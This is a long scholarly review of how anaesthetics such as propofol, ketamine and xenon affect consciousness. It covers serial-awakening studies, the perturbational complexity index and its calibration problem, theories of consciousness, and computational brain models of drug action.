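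Each man received a radioactive form of glucose that becomes trapped in active brain cells. For the next 40 minutes, he heard a recorded request every two and a half minutes to press two handles twice. The team then stopped the drug, tried to wake and interview him, and scanned him. Because the glucose had stayed trapped, the scan showed how active each brain region had been while he was drugged.

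With propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, men who had been disconnected for more of the tracer period had lower glucose use in the central thalamus (correlations of −0.79, −0.54 and −0.49, respectively). With S-ketamine there was no such relation (0.16). Drug concentrations did not differ significantly between responsive and unresponsive men, so differences in dose are unlikely to explain much of the result.

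Much of the cortex was less active than under saline even in men who kept responding on these three drugs. Connected consciousness can therefore persist despite a substantial drop in cortical metabolism, so researchers who find such a drop in an unresponsive patient can't assume that it explains the patient's state.

The thalamic finding is stronger for some drugs than for others. For dexmedetomidine, the team found no significant difference when it searched the whole brain and corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference was significant at one point in the central thalamus, but the team had picked that point because the three drugs together showed the largest difference there, so the test is partly circular. The S-ketamine group had only 20 men, seven of them unresponsive, so the study could have missed a modest drop.

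Across the four drugs, 72 men counted as unresponsive, but the researchers could interview only 40 of them, and none of those on S-ketamine. They classed the other 32 as disconnected without having their reports. Of the 40 interviewed, 24 described dreams or other disconnected experiences. Because the researchers grouped dreamers with non-dreamers, the study can't show how dreaming differs from having no experience.

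### Rival readings of an empty report

Someone who wakes and reports no experience may have had one and forgotten it, though the more obvious explanation is that he had none. The Turku researchers accept that the men's empty reports and reports of lost content establish only that they had no memory. Nilsen and colleagues add that the wide variation between studies suggests better methods might elicit more reports of dreams.

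The third possibility is an experience with no content to describe. Sleigh, Warnaby and Tracey, in *General anaesthesia as fragmentation of selfhood*, quote someone who became aware while coming round from an anaesthetic, at first without sight, hearing or bodily feeling, and called it probably the most peaceful experience of their life. Such a person might well say no if asked only whether they had dreamt. This account concerns emergence, but Sleigh and colleagues speculate that a bare sense of existing could last much longer, because connections within the back of the brain persist at propofol concentrations as high as 4 micrograms per millilitre. Nobody has reported an experience directly from that level, so the link between those connections and any feeling is conjecture.

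Prompt questioning mainly reduces how many dreams patients forget before the interview. Two studies in the review found more reports of dreaming when interviewers asked immediately after the breathing tube was removed than when they waited until the recovery room. But the three studies that examined timing within the first eight minutes detected no difference.

The Turku interviews show that a short delay can change answers in both directions. On five occasions, a man who had just said he had dreamt could not describe any content in the full interview. On nine others, a man who had been unsure went on to describe a dream, and on 15, a man who had said no described something related to the research setting. Some may have needed time to recall the experience, or may not have thought of it as a dream. Others may have drifted off during the scan between the two questions and described what they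 experienced then.

A memory can also survive a longer delay. In *Anesthetic dreaming, anesthesia awareness and patient satisfaction after deep sedation with propofol*, six of 51 patients reported a dream as soon as their operation ended. A seventh denied having dreamt, then reported a dream the next day and kept to her account in later interviews.

Even when questioned immediately, people can report only what they still remember on waking. Volunteers on a low dose of propofol could classify a spoken word within about a second but had forgotten most of the words half an hour later. An experience from the last few seconds before waking should therefore often be remembered, while one from ten minutes earlier may not be. If people report no experience when questioned immediately on waking, that is reasonable evidence that they had none in those last few seconds, provided that the dose was low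 enough for short-term memory to work.

### From sedation to surgical doses

Serial awakening is most informative about lightly sedated people, because they are the ones who wake. Among the Turku men given propofol, those the researchers could rouse the first time had a median blood concentration of 1.20 micrograms per millilitre, compared with 2.11 in those they could not. Both figures are below 2.7, the estimated concentration by which half of the volunteers given a slow infusion had reached the slow-wave plateau.

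The researchers found no sign that experience fades as the dose rises, within the range they could test. Men who reported a dream after their first unresponsive period on propofol had higher concentrations of the drug than those who reported other experiences. After the 50% increase in dose, participants still reported an experience in 22 of 31 interviews (71%). But those interviews took place a median of 15 minutes after the propofol infusion stopped and 32 minutes after the dexmedetomidine infusion stopped, long enough for participants to have dreamed during recovery.

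Results at higher doses are sparse. Sikka and colleagues describe an experiment in which none of six deeply unresponsive volunteers on propofol reported a dream, while all six on ketamine did. The propofol target in that dataset began at 3 micrograms per millilitre. The result fits the view that more propofol abolishes experience, but six people are too few to settle it. Even if nearly 40% of people on that dose would report a dream, about one in twenty groups of six would report none.

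An operation adds opioids, other drugs and a wound, any of which might suppress dreams, change them or make the patient aware of the room. The anaesthetist also has to let the drugs wear off before asking about dreams, so it is again hard to tell when a dream occurred. (An operator could wake a copy of an emulated brain without waiting.) One partial solution would be to play a different recording at each stage of surgery and see which, if any, appeared in patients' dreams. This could date dreams that included a recording, but not dreams drawn entirely from memory.

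## Measuring the capacity for experience without a report

Researchers cannot wake a patient on a surgical dose of propofol to ask what she has just experienced, so they have looked for a measurement that they can make while the drug is acting and that does not depend on memory, movement or hearing. The best-known candidate is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how varied and widespread the brain's response to a magnetic or electrical pulse is.

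### From a pulse to a number

An experience has many distinct features, but the person has it as a single whole. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, reasoned that a brain capable of experience therefore needs regions that behave differently (differentiation) and influence one another (integration). Most earlier EEG measures captured only one of the two. A measure of synchrony alone could give a high score to a generalised seizure, in which huge numbers of neurons fire together.

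PCI combines the two in five steps:

1. Hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and deliver a brief pulse, which sets off a current in a patch of cortex. Repeat this 150 times or more and average the responses from 60 EEG electrodes, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
2. Estimate from the scalp voltages which parts of the cortex were active at each moment in the first 300 milliseconds.
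3. Draw up a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. Enter a 1 wherever the activity is significantly different from the activity before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else.
4. Compress the grid with the Lempel–Ziv method, a relative of the programs that shrink computer files, and count how many distinct phrases it needs.
5. Correct this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of ones.

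The last step uses the formula

PCI = (c × log₂ L) ÷ (L × H)

Here c is the number of phrases, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of ones.

Two 16-digit strings, each with eight ones, show how the counting works. The method reads each string from the left and ends a phrase as soon as its digits form a run that has not occurred earlier in the string. An earlier occurrence counts even if it overlaps with the phrase.

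- Repetitive: 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, which makes three phrases, because everything after the second digit copies what came before.
- Varied: 0 | 001 | 10 | 111 | 010 | 1100, which makes six.

Half the digits are ones, so H is 1, and log₂ 16 is 4. The scores are 3 × 4 ÷ 16 = 0.75 and 6 × 4 ÷ 16 = 1.5. Both are too high because the strings are so short. A long random string scores close to 1, while an alternating string of 1,024 digits still needs only three phrases, so it scores 3 × 10 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.03.

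Dividing by H makes the score depend mainly on the pattern of activity rather than the amount. A response scores low if it is confined to one spot, because its ones form a simple block, or if it covers the whole cortex but every region does the same thing. Casali showed both cases in one volunteer. During deep sleep, a weak pulse caused a brief local response (PCI 0.21) and a strong one caused a slow wave across much of the cortex (0.23). When the same person was awake, the weak pulse gave 0.51.

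Many researchers compress a resting EEG without any pulse. But random noise and muscle activity compress badly, so they make a resting EEG look more complex than the brain activity behind it. A pulse also tests what the brain can do, not only what it is doing. Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) therefore call PCI a measure of the "capacity for consciousness" in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*. PCI doesn't seem to measure how rich or strange an experience is. Psilocybin can change experience dramatically, but it did not significantly change PCI in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* (2023).

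### Where the dividing line came from

Casali's team measured PCI in 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries:

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Midazolam (up to 0.2 mg/kg), unresponsive | 6 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Xenon (about 62.5% of inhaled gas), unresponsive | 6 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Propofol, unresponsive to mild shaking | 6 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
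| Propofol, rousable by a loud voice or mild shaking | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Vegetative state (awake but showing only reflexes) | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (some purposeful behaviour) | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The published cutoff, 0.31, is the highest score among healthy people whom the team took to be unconscious. Every patient with signs of consciousness scored above it. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and described a dream when woken.

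No other measure at the time separated individuals so cleanly, but the highest score in the vegetative state and the lowest in the minimally conscious state differ by only 0.01. Casali calls the study "hypothesis-generating" and asks for tests in a larger, independent group. According to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, purposeful behaviour comes with high PCI in roughly 95% of cases, which would mean that about one in twenty people who behave purposefully get a low score.

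PCI would also be awkward to use during surgery because each measurement needs 150 to 200 pulses, which takes five to eight minutes at about one pulse every two seconds. Forearm responses just after intubation occur in a window of about two minutes, so a single PCI value could average a period of consciousness with several minutes of a different state.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine compared

If PCI measured only responsiveness, it would be low in anyone who had stopped reacting. Ketamine can test this, because people on it can be completely unresponsive and still dream. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to one of the three drugs and deepened the anaesthesia until they no longer responded to any stimulus. The team measured PCI before and during the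 anaesthesia. A few minutes after the volunteers had recovered, the team asked them about their experiences.

| | Propofol | Xenon | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Response to the pulse | Stayed near the coil and faded | One large slow wave that spread everywhere | Moved among distant regions, as in wakefulness |
| Average PCI when awake | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Average PCI on the drug (range) | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.30) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.24) | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.55) |
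| Slow waves per minute in the resting EEG | 13 | 24 | 3 |
| Volunteers who reported an experience | 0 | 0 | 6 |

(One volunteer on xenon thought he or she had felt something just before waking, but could not recall what.)

All six people on ketamine described long, vivid, emotional dreams that had nothing to do with the laboratory, and they confirmed their accounts an hour later. Four of them also hallucinated distortions of the room as they woke, but could distinguish these from the earlier dreams. This makes it less likely that the dreams happened only during recovery.

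The comparison is good evidence that PCI does not merely track responsiveness. PCI also can't simply reflect which receptor a drug blocks, since xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors but had opposite effects on it. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that xenon, unlike ketamine, also opens potassium channels that let large areas of cortex fall silent together. But only the people on ketamine dreamt, so the experiment can't separate experience from ketamine's other effects.

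The evidence on these three drugs is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) uses data from 15 volunteers in the same experiments, and *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) also uses the three-drug recordings. Several papers reporting that a new measure separates ketamine from propofol and xenon may therefore all rely on data from the same few people.

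Results from rats agree for the conventional drugs. Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, used electrodes inside the skull and found that the response became far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane. With ketamine, the response lost complexity mainly at the higher of two doses. Kordas adds that the drug's effect depends on which region of cortex researchers examine. If PCI tracks experience, ketamine dreams should disappear at high doses. Rats can't report dreams, but researchers could test this in volunteers by measuring PCI and collecting reports at two doses.

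Dexmedetomidine would provide another test. Volunteers on it often dream, so PCI should stay high in many of them even when they don't respond. According to *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a 2025 trial protocol, the drug's effect on this kind of complexity was still unknown.

### Resting EEG and criticality

A measure that needed only a resting EEG would be much easier to use in an operating theatre. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019) proposed one for the same three drugs in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*. Their measure is based on how steeply the EEG's power falls from low to high frequencies.

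The three-drug data can't show whether such a measure is specific to experience. Casey's serial-awakening study compared reports within each drug and found that none of the ten resting measures it tested, including this one, was specific to experience. The complexity measures in the repeated-awakening study weren't specific to it either. A resting EEG can therefore distinguish groups of people on different drugs without reliably showing whether a particular patient is dreaming.

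Resting activity may still contain some of the information that a pulse reveals. One line of research looks for criticality, a balance between order and disorder at which activity can spread widely without dying out or taking over the whole brain. In the simplest model, each active neuron activates an average of σ others. If σ is below 1, a single active neuron sets off an avalanche that averages 1 ÷ (1 − σ) neurons in total, which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 100 when σ is 0.99. If σ is above 1, avalanches can grow without limit. If σ is near 1, they come in all sizes, which gives the brain many possible patterns of activity.

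Kordas reviews a comparison of propofol, xenon and ketamine in which the brain moved away from criticality in the states without reported experience. Properties of the resting EEG also varied with the perturbational complexity index (PCI). In another study, propofol made neuronal avalanches smaller and shorter, while ketamine preserved more of the waking pattern. Criticality thus seems more closely associated with reported experience than with responsiveness.

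The measurements are open to dispute, however. Researchers usually look for a power law, a mathematical relation between the size of avalanches and how often they occur. *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* (2022) notes that systems that are not critical can produce one too. Bonhomme and colleagues list studies in which propofol moved the brain away from criticality but preserved its scale-free organisation, the property that power laws describe. Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2020), in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, point out that many signs of criticality were found in cultured neurons or anaesthetised rats. Criticality therefore can't be enough for experience unless cultured neurons have experiences, though it may still be necessary.

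A single reading could also be misleading because the anaesthetised brain does not stay in one state. Kordas reports that in rats kept at constant concentrations of desflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, brain activity switched spontaneously among seven patterns. Six combined strong slow waves with low complexity. The seventh had weaker slow waves and higher complexity, even though it appeared during deep anaesthesia. Nobody knows whether the rats experienced anything during this seventh pattern, but hourly sampling could easily miss it.

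### The calibration problem

The dividing line at 0.31 is only as reliable as the labels researchers gave the states on either side. Casali writes that the level of consciousness in the reference states "was known", but the team classified volunteers on drugs by their failure to respond and sleepers by their sleep stage. Later work relies on reports. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, for example, defines unconsciousness as states associated with reports of "no experience". Neither method can distinguish someone who had no experience from someone who had one and forgot it.

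Suppose a drug left experience intact but always erased the memory of it. Everyone who took it would report no experience, and researchers would label the state unconscious. If the drug also lowered PCI, they would wrongly treat a low PCI as a sign of unconsciousness. Testing more volunteers would not reveal the mistake, because they too would report no experience. Nilsen and colleagues describe a similar circularity in which researchers may test theories of consciousness against the same intuitions about sleep and anaesthesia that shaped the theories.

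Some of the low PCI values that helped to define unconsciousness may have come from people who were dreaming. Nilsen and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 70% of awakenings from non-REM sleep, including its deepest stages, produced reports of dreaming. Even at 20%, the chance that none of Casali's six sleepers was dreaming would be only about 26% (0.8⁶). If any of them were, either PCI can be low during a dream, or averaging over several minutes of pulses hid the dream's effect.

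Sarasso and colleagues reply that the 12 people on propofol or xenon are unlikely to have all forgotten their dreams, since they had healthy memories, received a single drug and answered questions within minutes of recovering. How unlikely depends on how thoroughly the drugs erase memory. If each dreamer had a 50% chance of forgetting, the chance of 12 blank reports would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.5¹²). But if each had a 94% chance, the figure that the forearm cohorts allow for people who had just answered commands, it would be 48%. The forearm patients had other drugs and much later interviews, so 94% is probably too high for these volunteers. Still, a healthy memory before the drug is weak evidence that they would have remembered their dreams, because Lindsay's volunteers forgot most of the words they heard at about a quarter of the propofol concentration at which Sarasso's recordings began.

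A better reply is that Casali derived the formula from a theory of what experience requires, rather than fitting it to the reports. The same formula then gave low values in sleep, under three drugs and after severe brain damage, so PCI is unlikely to be an accidental pattern in one dataset. However, people in all these states cannot report at the time and, in most cases, remember little afterwards, so the agreement across states does not remove the doubt about their labels.

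The most persuasive reply is that there is no obvious reason why a drug that only stopped the hippocampus from storing events would also stop a pulse over the premotor cortex from spreading. The volunteers whom Casali's team could still rouse on propofol had PCI scores above 0.31, although propofol impairs memory at doses that leave people responsive. Their scores were also below the waking range, so the comparison isn't clean. A better test would measure PCI in patients with hippocampal damage, or in people who chat normally on a low dose of midazolam and later remember nothing. High scores in both groups would be strong evidence that PCI doesn't fall merely because memory fails.

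The calibration problem affects low scores much more than high ones. Locked-in patients can say they are conscious, and people on ketamine describe their dreams, so high PCI has independent support as a sign of experience. Low PCI has no comparable support, because nobody can testify to having experienced nothing. Nilsen and colleagues recommend treating measures like this as positive markers, which show how closely a brain resembles a waking one. They would leave open whether a low score means unconsciousness. This is sensible for research but hard to apply in an operating theatre, where patients want to know what a low score means.

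Comparing reports within a single state avoids some of the difficulty. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2019) did this in sleepers, using magnetic pulses, so it did not have to compare one drug with another. Waking people repeatedly from propofol, at doses that allow it, could provide similar comparisons of the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

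### What three theories say an anaesthetic must do

Low PCI under propofol means that cortical regions no longer interact in a widespread and varied way. Whether that ends experience depends on what experience requires, and the leading theories differ on this.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when activity spreads widely through the cortex and is sustained, so that many specialised systems can use it. On this theory, an anaesthetic must stop this broadcasting to abolish experience, but it can leave the early processing of sounds and pictures intact. Evidence from propofol largely fits this, since sounds still activate the auditory cortex but the activity rarely spreads much further. Kordas also describes brain scans of macaques in which anaesthesia made local events less able to trigger activity elsewhere.

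Ketamine is a harder case for this theory. Workspace theorists have often taken the P3b, a late brain wave that follows a noticed, unexpected sound, as a sign of broadcasting. Sarasso and colleagues point out that ketamine suppresses the P3b as much as propofol does, even at doses too low to anaesthetise, and that people who are awake but not attending to the sound may also lack it. A defender can reply that the P3b shows only whether the brain broadcasts a sound from outside, and that a dreaming brain broadcasts contents of its own. That is reasonable, but then the usual tests with sounds can't show whether an anaesthetised patient's workspace has stopped working.

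Integrated information theory starts from the structure of experience. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it is both differentiated and integrated, so that the whole does something its parts could not do separately. An anaesthetic can therefore abolish consciousness by breaking the cortex into isolated pieces or by making all of it do the same thing. Propofol seems to do the first and xenon the second. Ketamine does neither at the dose Sarasso and colleagues used, and it leaves people dreaming. The synchronised firing of layer 5 cells in anaesthetised mice also fits the theory, as a loss of differentiation.

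This is the closest match between a theory and the anaesthetic data, but it is less surprising because Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, also helped to develop PCI. PCI is also not Φ, the quantity that the theory identifies with consciousness. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, note that there is no agreed way to calculate Φ and that exact predictions may be computationally intractable. PCI's success supports the idea that experience needs complex interactions in the cortex. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that consciousness is integrated information, since someone who accepted a different theory could expect the same results.

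According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the sensory areas is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. These loops can be local, without involving the frontal cortex. To abolish experience, an anaesthetic must break them, but the forward sweep may continue. In mice, isoflurane weakens feedback from other cortical areas more than feedforward input, and Kordas describes a similar bias in flies. The timing of PCI is also consistent with the theory. Casali found that complexity grew at about the same rate in all states immediately after the pulse. Waking responses became more complex than the others at around 100 milliseconds, roughly when returning signals would have had time to build up.

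The weakening of frontal feedback under ketamine counts against theories that require the frontal cortex to take part, more than against recurrent processing theory. Evidence against recurrent processing theory would be local loops in the sensory cortex that kept working in patients who experienced nothing, or stopped in people having vivid visual dreams. Some connections within the back of the brain persist at propofol concentrations of 4 micrograms per millilitre. However, Sarasso and colleagues found low PCI on propofol whether they stimulated the premotor or the parietal cortex, so the surviving connections evidently did not support a complex response.

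All three theories imply that propofol should abolish experience if the dose is high enough to stop the process each one requires. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the theories were independent. Cofré and colleagues observe that the workspace and integrated information theories may make compatible predictions about human brains. Theorists have also been explaining much the same contrasts between wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia, using the same uncertain labels for which states involve experience. A theory built on the assumption that anaesthetised people have no experience can't provide independent evidence for that assumption.

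## Anaesthetic drugs simulated in brain models

Neuroscientists already imitate anaesthetics by changing the numerical settings of brain models. These models are much simpler than an emulation would have to be, and they don't reproduce anyone's thoughts or behaviour. But researchers can use them to find which changes to neurons and synapses are enough to turn activity like that of a waking brain into activity like that of an anaesthetised one. They can also change one setting at a time, whereas a drug acts on many targets at once.

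Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, simulated the effects of two kinds of anaesthetic from the synapse to the whole cortex. Their work shows that changing a few model settings can have large effects, but that it is hard to tell which setting caused them.

### From a receptor to a time constant

When a signal reaches a synapse, channels open in the receiving neuron and its conductance (how easily current flows through its membrane) jumps, then decays. Propofol keeps the chloride channels of GABA-A receptors open for longer, which Sacha and colleagues model by lengthening the decay time of inhibitory signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds. Ketamine and xenon block NMDA receptors, which cuts excitatory signals short, so the team shortens the excitatory decay time from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds.

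In the model, the conductance t milliseconds after a single incoming spike is

g(t) = Q × e^(−t/τ)

Here Q is the peak conductance and τ is the decay time. The total conductance over the whole event is the area under this curve, Q × τ. The simulated drugs change τ but not Q:

- Inhibition: the total rises from 5 nS × 5 ms = 25 nS·ms to 5 × 7 = 35, which is 40% more.
- Excitation: the total falls from 1.5 nS × 5 ms = 7.5 nS·ms to 1.5 × 3.75 = 5.6, which is 25% less.

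These changes add up across many synapses. Each simulated neuron receives input from about 100 inhibitory neurons. If each of them fired ten times a second, their combined conductance would average 25 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance) at the waking setting and 35 nS at the propofol setting. The neuron's own resting leak conductance is only 10 nS.

Sacha and colleagues also changed a third setting, adaptation. Each time an excitatory neuron fires, it adds to a current that hinders further firing and fades over about half a second. In the whole-cortex simulations, they raised the amount added per spike from 5 to 30 picoamperes (pA) for both kinds of drug. In a neuron firing steadily four times a second, the adaptation current would average 10 pA at the waking setting (5 × 4 × 0.5) and 60 pA at the drug setting.

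The increase in adaptation has some biological basis. Adaptation grows during non-REM sleep because acetylcholine falls, and propofol also affects acetylcholine, although this is not its main action. But the increase means that the propofol simulation differs from the waking one in two ways.

### From neurons to a cortex

The team began with a circuit of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, in which any neuron has a 5% chance of connecting to any other. Each neuron is a single point with a voltage and, if it is excitatory, an adaptation current. It fires when its voltage passes a threshold, and the voltage then resets.

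A cortex of 68 such circuits would contain 680,000 neurons, too many for running a simulation over and over with different settings. Sacha and colleagues therefore replaced each circuit with a mean-field model, a set of equations for the average activity of its neurons. The main ingredient is a transfer function, which gives a neuron's firing rate from the rates of the neurons that feed it. In simplified form,

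firing rate = (chance that the voltage is above threshold) ÷ (typical duration of a voltage fluctuation)

For example, if the voltage is above threshold 2% of the time and fluctuations last 10 milliseconds, the neuron fires 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2 times a second. The synaptic decay times help determine the average voltage and the size and duration of its fluctuations, so the averaged model still includes a drug's effect on them. The threshold in the formula varies. The team used a version that earlier researchers had fitted to simulations of single neurons, because the simple formula is too crude on its own.

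Each region then needs only three equations, for the firing rate of its excitatory neurons, the firing rate of its inhibitory neurons, and its adaptation. The equation for each firing rate has the form

T × dν/dt = F − ν

where ν is the current firing rate, F is the rate that the transfer function gives for the current input, and T sets how quickly ν moves towards F. The whole cortex takes 3 × 68 = 204 equations.

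The team joined the regions using a connectome, a map of the nerve tracts between them made from human brain scans. It gives each connection's strength and length, and signals take longer to travel along longer tracts. Only excitatory signals pass between regions, while inhibition acts within them. Random input keeps the activity irregular.

### How the simulated cortex begins to produce slow waves

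At the waking settings, a circuit with no outside input has two stable states, silence and self-sustaining activity. Sacha and colleagues tested for the active state by stimulating the network of spiking neurons for 120 milliseconds and measuring how long it stayed active afterwards. The activity continued when inhibitory signals were short and adaptation was weak, but soon stopped when inhibitory signals were longer.

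Slow waves appear when a circuit alternates between activity and silence. During a burst of firing, adaptation builds up until the circuit can no longer sustain its activity and falls silent. Adaptation then fades until the circuit can sustain activity again, and incoming signals can restart it. Propofol also produces this alternation between active (Up) and silent (Down) states in patients.

Self-sustaining activity disappears above a critical level of adaptation, which depends on the synaptic decay time. This level is lower when inhibition lasts longer or excitation is briefer. In the spiking network, changing the decay time alone produced slow waves. Adaptation was fixed at 10 pA when inhibition was prolonged and at 20 pA when excitation was shortened.

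Raising adaptation alone to 120 pA, with both decay times left at 5 milliseconds, also produced slow waves. This setting was meant to imitate non-REM sleep. *Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity--weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (2025) reports the same effect of strong adaptation in a similar whole-brain model. Slow waves in a simulation can therefore result from a change in inhibition, excitation or adaptation.

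### Comparing the simulation with brain scans and PCI

The team tested the whole-cortex model in two ways. First, they measured structure–function coupling, which is how closely the pattern of correlated activity between regions matches the map of physical connections. In human brain scans, this match is closer under propofol and in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness, but not under ketamine. Second, they simulated the perturbational complexity index (PCI) by briefly stimulating one region towards the front of the right hemisphere and measuring the complexity of the response, with 60 runs for each state.

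| Simulated state | Inhibitory decay | Excitatory decay | Adaptation | Structure–function coupling | Simulated PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 pA | Baseline | Highest |
| Propofol-like | 7 ms | 5 ms | 30 pA | Closer | Lowest, with NMDA blockade |
| NMDA blockade | 5 ms | 3.75 ms | 30 pA | No closer | Lowest, with propofol |
| Non-REM sleep | 5 ms | 5 ms | 120 pA | Closer | Below wakefulness, above both drugs |

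In the waking simulation, the response spread widely and some regions joined in late. In the other three states, only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the stimulus. The model also reproduced the direction of each change in structure–function coupling, although it exaggerated the size of the increase under propofol. Destexhe (2026), in *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales*, concludes that the model's activity has much in common with that of an anaesthetised brain. (He is a co-author of the 2025 study.)

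The results for NMDA blockade are less convincing. In the structure–function test, the simulated state matched people on ketamine. In the PCI test, it matched people on xenon but not the volunteers on ketamine in Sarasso's experiment, whose PCI stayed near waking levels. Sacha and colleagues compare their simulations with human PCI data for midazolam, xenon and propofol, but not ketamine. Using a different complexity measure, Varley and colleagues found that ketamine reduced complexity much less than propofol did, even at surgical doses.

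A single setting for NMDA blockade can't represent both ketamine and xenon, and the model leaves out their other targets (HCN1 channels for ketamine, perhaps potassium channels for xenon). An operator who used the NMDA setting as "simulated ketamine" might wrongly conclude that ketamine prevents the complex responses that accompany dreaming.

### Several possible causes for one signal

Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe reviewed this method and its limits in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (August 2026). Their main criticism of the whole-cortex results is that both simulated drugs combine a synaptic change with a sixfold increase in adaptation, so the changes in coupling or PCI can't be attributed to the synaptic change alone. This matters in practice because adaptation by itself lowered PCI and tightened structure–function coupling in the sleep simulation, though at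 a much higher setting.

Running the whole-cortex model with each change on its own would separate their effects. If longer inhibition lowered PCI while adaptation stayed at 5 pA, the case for a synaptic cause of the drop would be much stronger. In the spiking network, a synaptic change can already bring on slow waves, but that circuit is too small to test whether a response reaches distant regions.

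Bossard and colleagues also point out that the model has only one kind of excitatory conductance, which combines the fast AMPA receptors with the slower NMDA receptors. Shortening its decay time therefore changes the whole excitatory signal, whereas ketamine blocks only the NMDA part. They describe the settings as effective stand-ins for drug actions, not as a model of particular receptors or drug concentration.

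Even a perfect match with a patient's EEG or brain scan would not identify the cause, because different combinations of settings can produce the same signal. *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness* (Luppi et al., 2022), for example, describes a different model that includes a map of where GABA receptors occur in the human cortex. Strengthening local inhibition according to this map reproduced brain activity under propofol. But randomising the connections between regions, without simulating the drug, also produced activity typical of lost consciousness.

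The reduction works best when neurons fire irregularly and with little synchrony, which they don't do during slow waves, so researchers have to check the equations against simulated spiking neurons in that state. The model also uses identical cells in all 68 regions, although real regions differ in their receptors and circuits. It is called "whole-brain" but represents only the cortex, so it has no thalamus. Because it treats each neuron as a point, it also has no apical dendrites that could decouple from the cell body.

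The model's synapses also have fixed strengths, so it can't learn and can't be used to test whether an anaesthetic causes amnesia. But simulated PCI fell even though the model had no memory to disrupt, so a drop in PCI doesn't require a failure of memory. The simulation can't show whether blocking memory in a brain that has it would also lower PCI.

### A thalamic model of propofol's alpha rhythm

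A model of the cortex without the thalamus is poorly suited to studying the alpha rhythm that propofol produces over the front of the head. Soplata, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, simulated this rhythm with only 100 neurons, but in much more detail, using separate equations for several kinds of ion channel. Fifty of the neurons were thalamocortical cells, which send signals to the cortex, and fifty were inhibitory cells of the thalamic reticular nucleus.

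To imitate a low dose of propofol, the team doubled both the peak conductance and the decay time of GABA-A synapses. For a high dose, they tripled both. If the decay is roughly exponential, the total inhibition per event is four times normal at the low dose and nine times normal at the high dose, compared with 1.4 times in the simulation by Sacha and colleagues. These numbers don't correspond to the same concentration of propofol, and a setting that works in one model can't simply be copied into another.

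Before the simulated drug, the thalamic network settled into silence. At either dose, it fired continuously in the alpha range (8 to 12 Hz), through a repeating cycle:

1. Thalamocortical cells fire and excite the reticular cells.
2. The reticular cells fire a burst, which inhibits the thalamocortical cells. Propofol makes this inhibition stronger and longer.
3. The inhibition lowers the voltage of the thalamocortical cells enough to make a set of calcium channels, the T-type channels, ready to open again.
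4. As the inhibition fades, these channels open and the thalamocortical cells fire another burst.

Stronger inhibition therefore makes these cells fire more regularly, because it resets the T-type channels that trigger the next burst. Without propofol, the same network can produce sleep spindles, but they soon die away because the H-current builds up and keeps the cells' voltage too high for the channels to reset. Under simulated propofol, the inhibition outweighs the H-current and the rhythm continues.

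Propofol also weakens the H-current, so Soplata and colleagues tried reducing it without changing GABA-A. The network produced spindles and slower rhythms, but no sustained alpha. However, the thalamus produced no rhythm unless the H-current was below a certain strength. The whole-cortex study lacks this kind of comparison, in which one drug action changes while the other stays fixed.

The team then added slow waves arriving from the cortex. Alpha waves are strongest in the troughs of the slow waves around the time patients stop responding, and at the peaks when the anaesthesia is deeper. The model reproduced both patterns, and changing the background excitation was enough to switch between them. But the team imposed the slow waves on the thalamus, so the model can't show how the thalamus and cortex produce the full pattern together.

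People who are awake with their eyes closed have alpha waves at the back of the head. Propofol abolishes these, and alpha appears at the front instead. A model that Kordas reviews attributes the two changes to different actions of the drug. In the model, weakening the H-current silenced thalamic cells that may support the alpha at the back, while strengthening GABA inhibition produced the alpha at the front. Simulating propofol by changing a single parameter could therefore miss one of the two changes.

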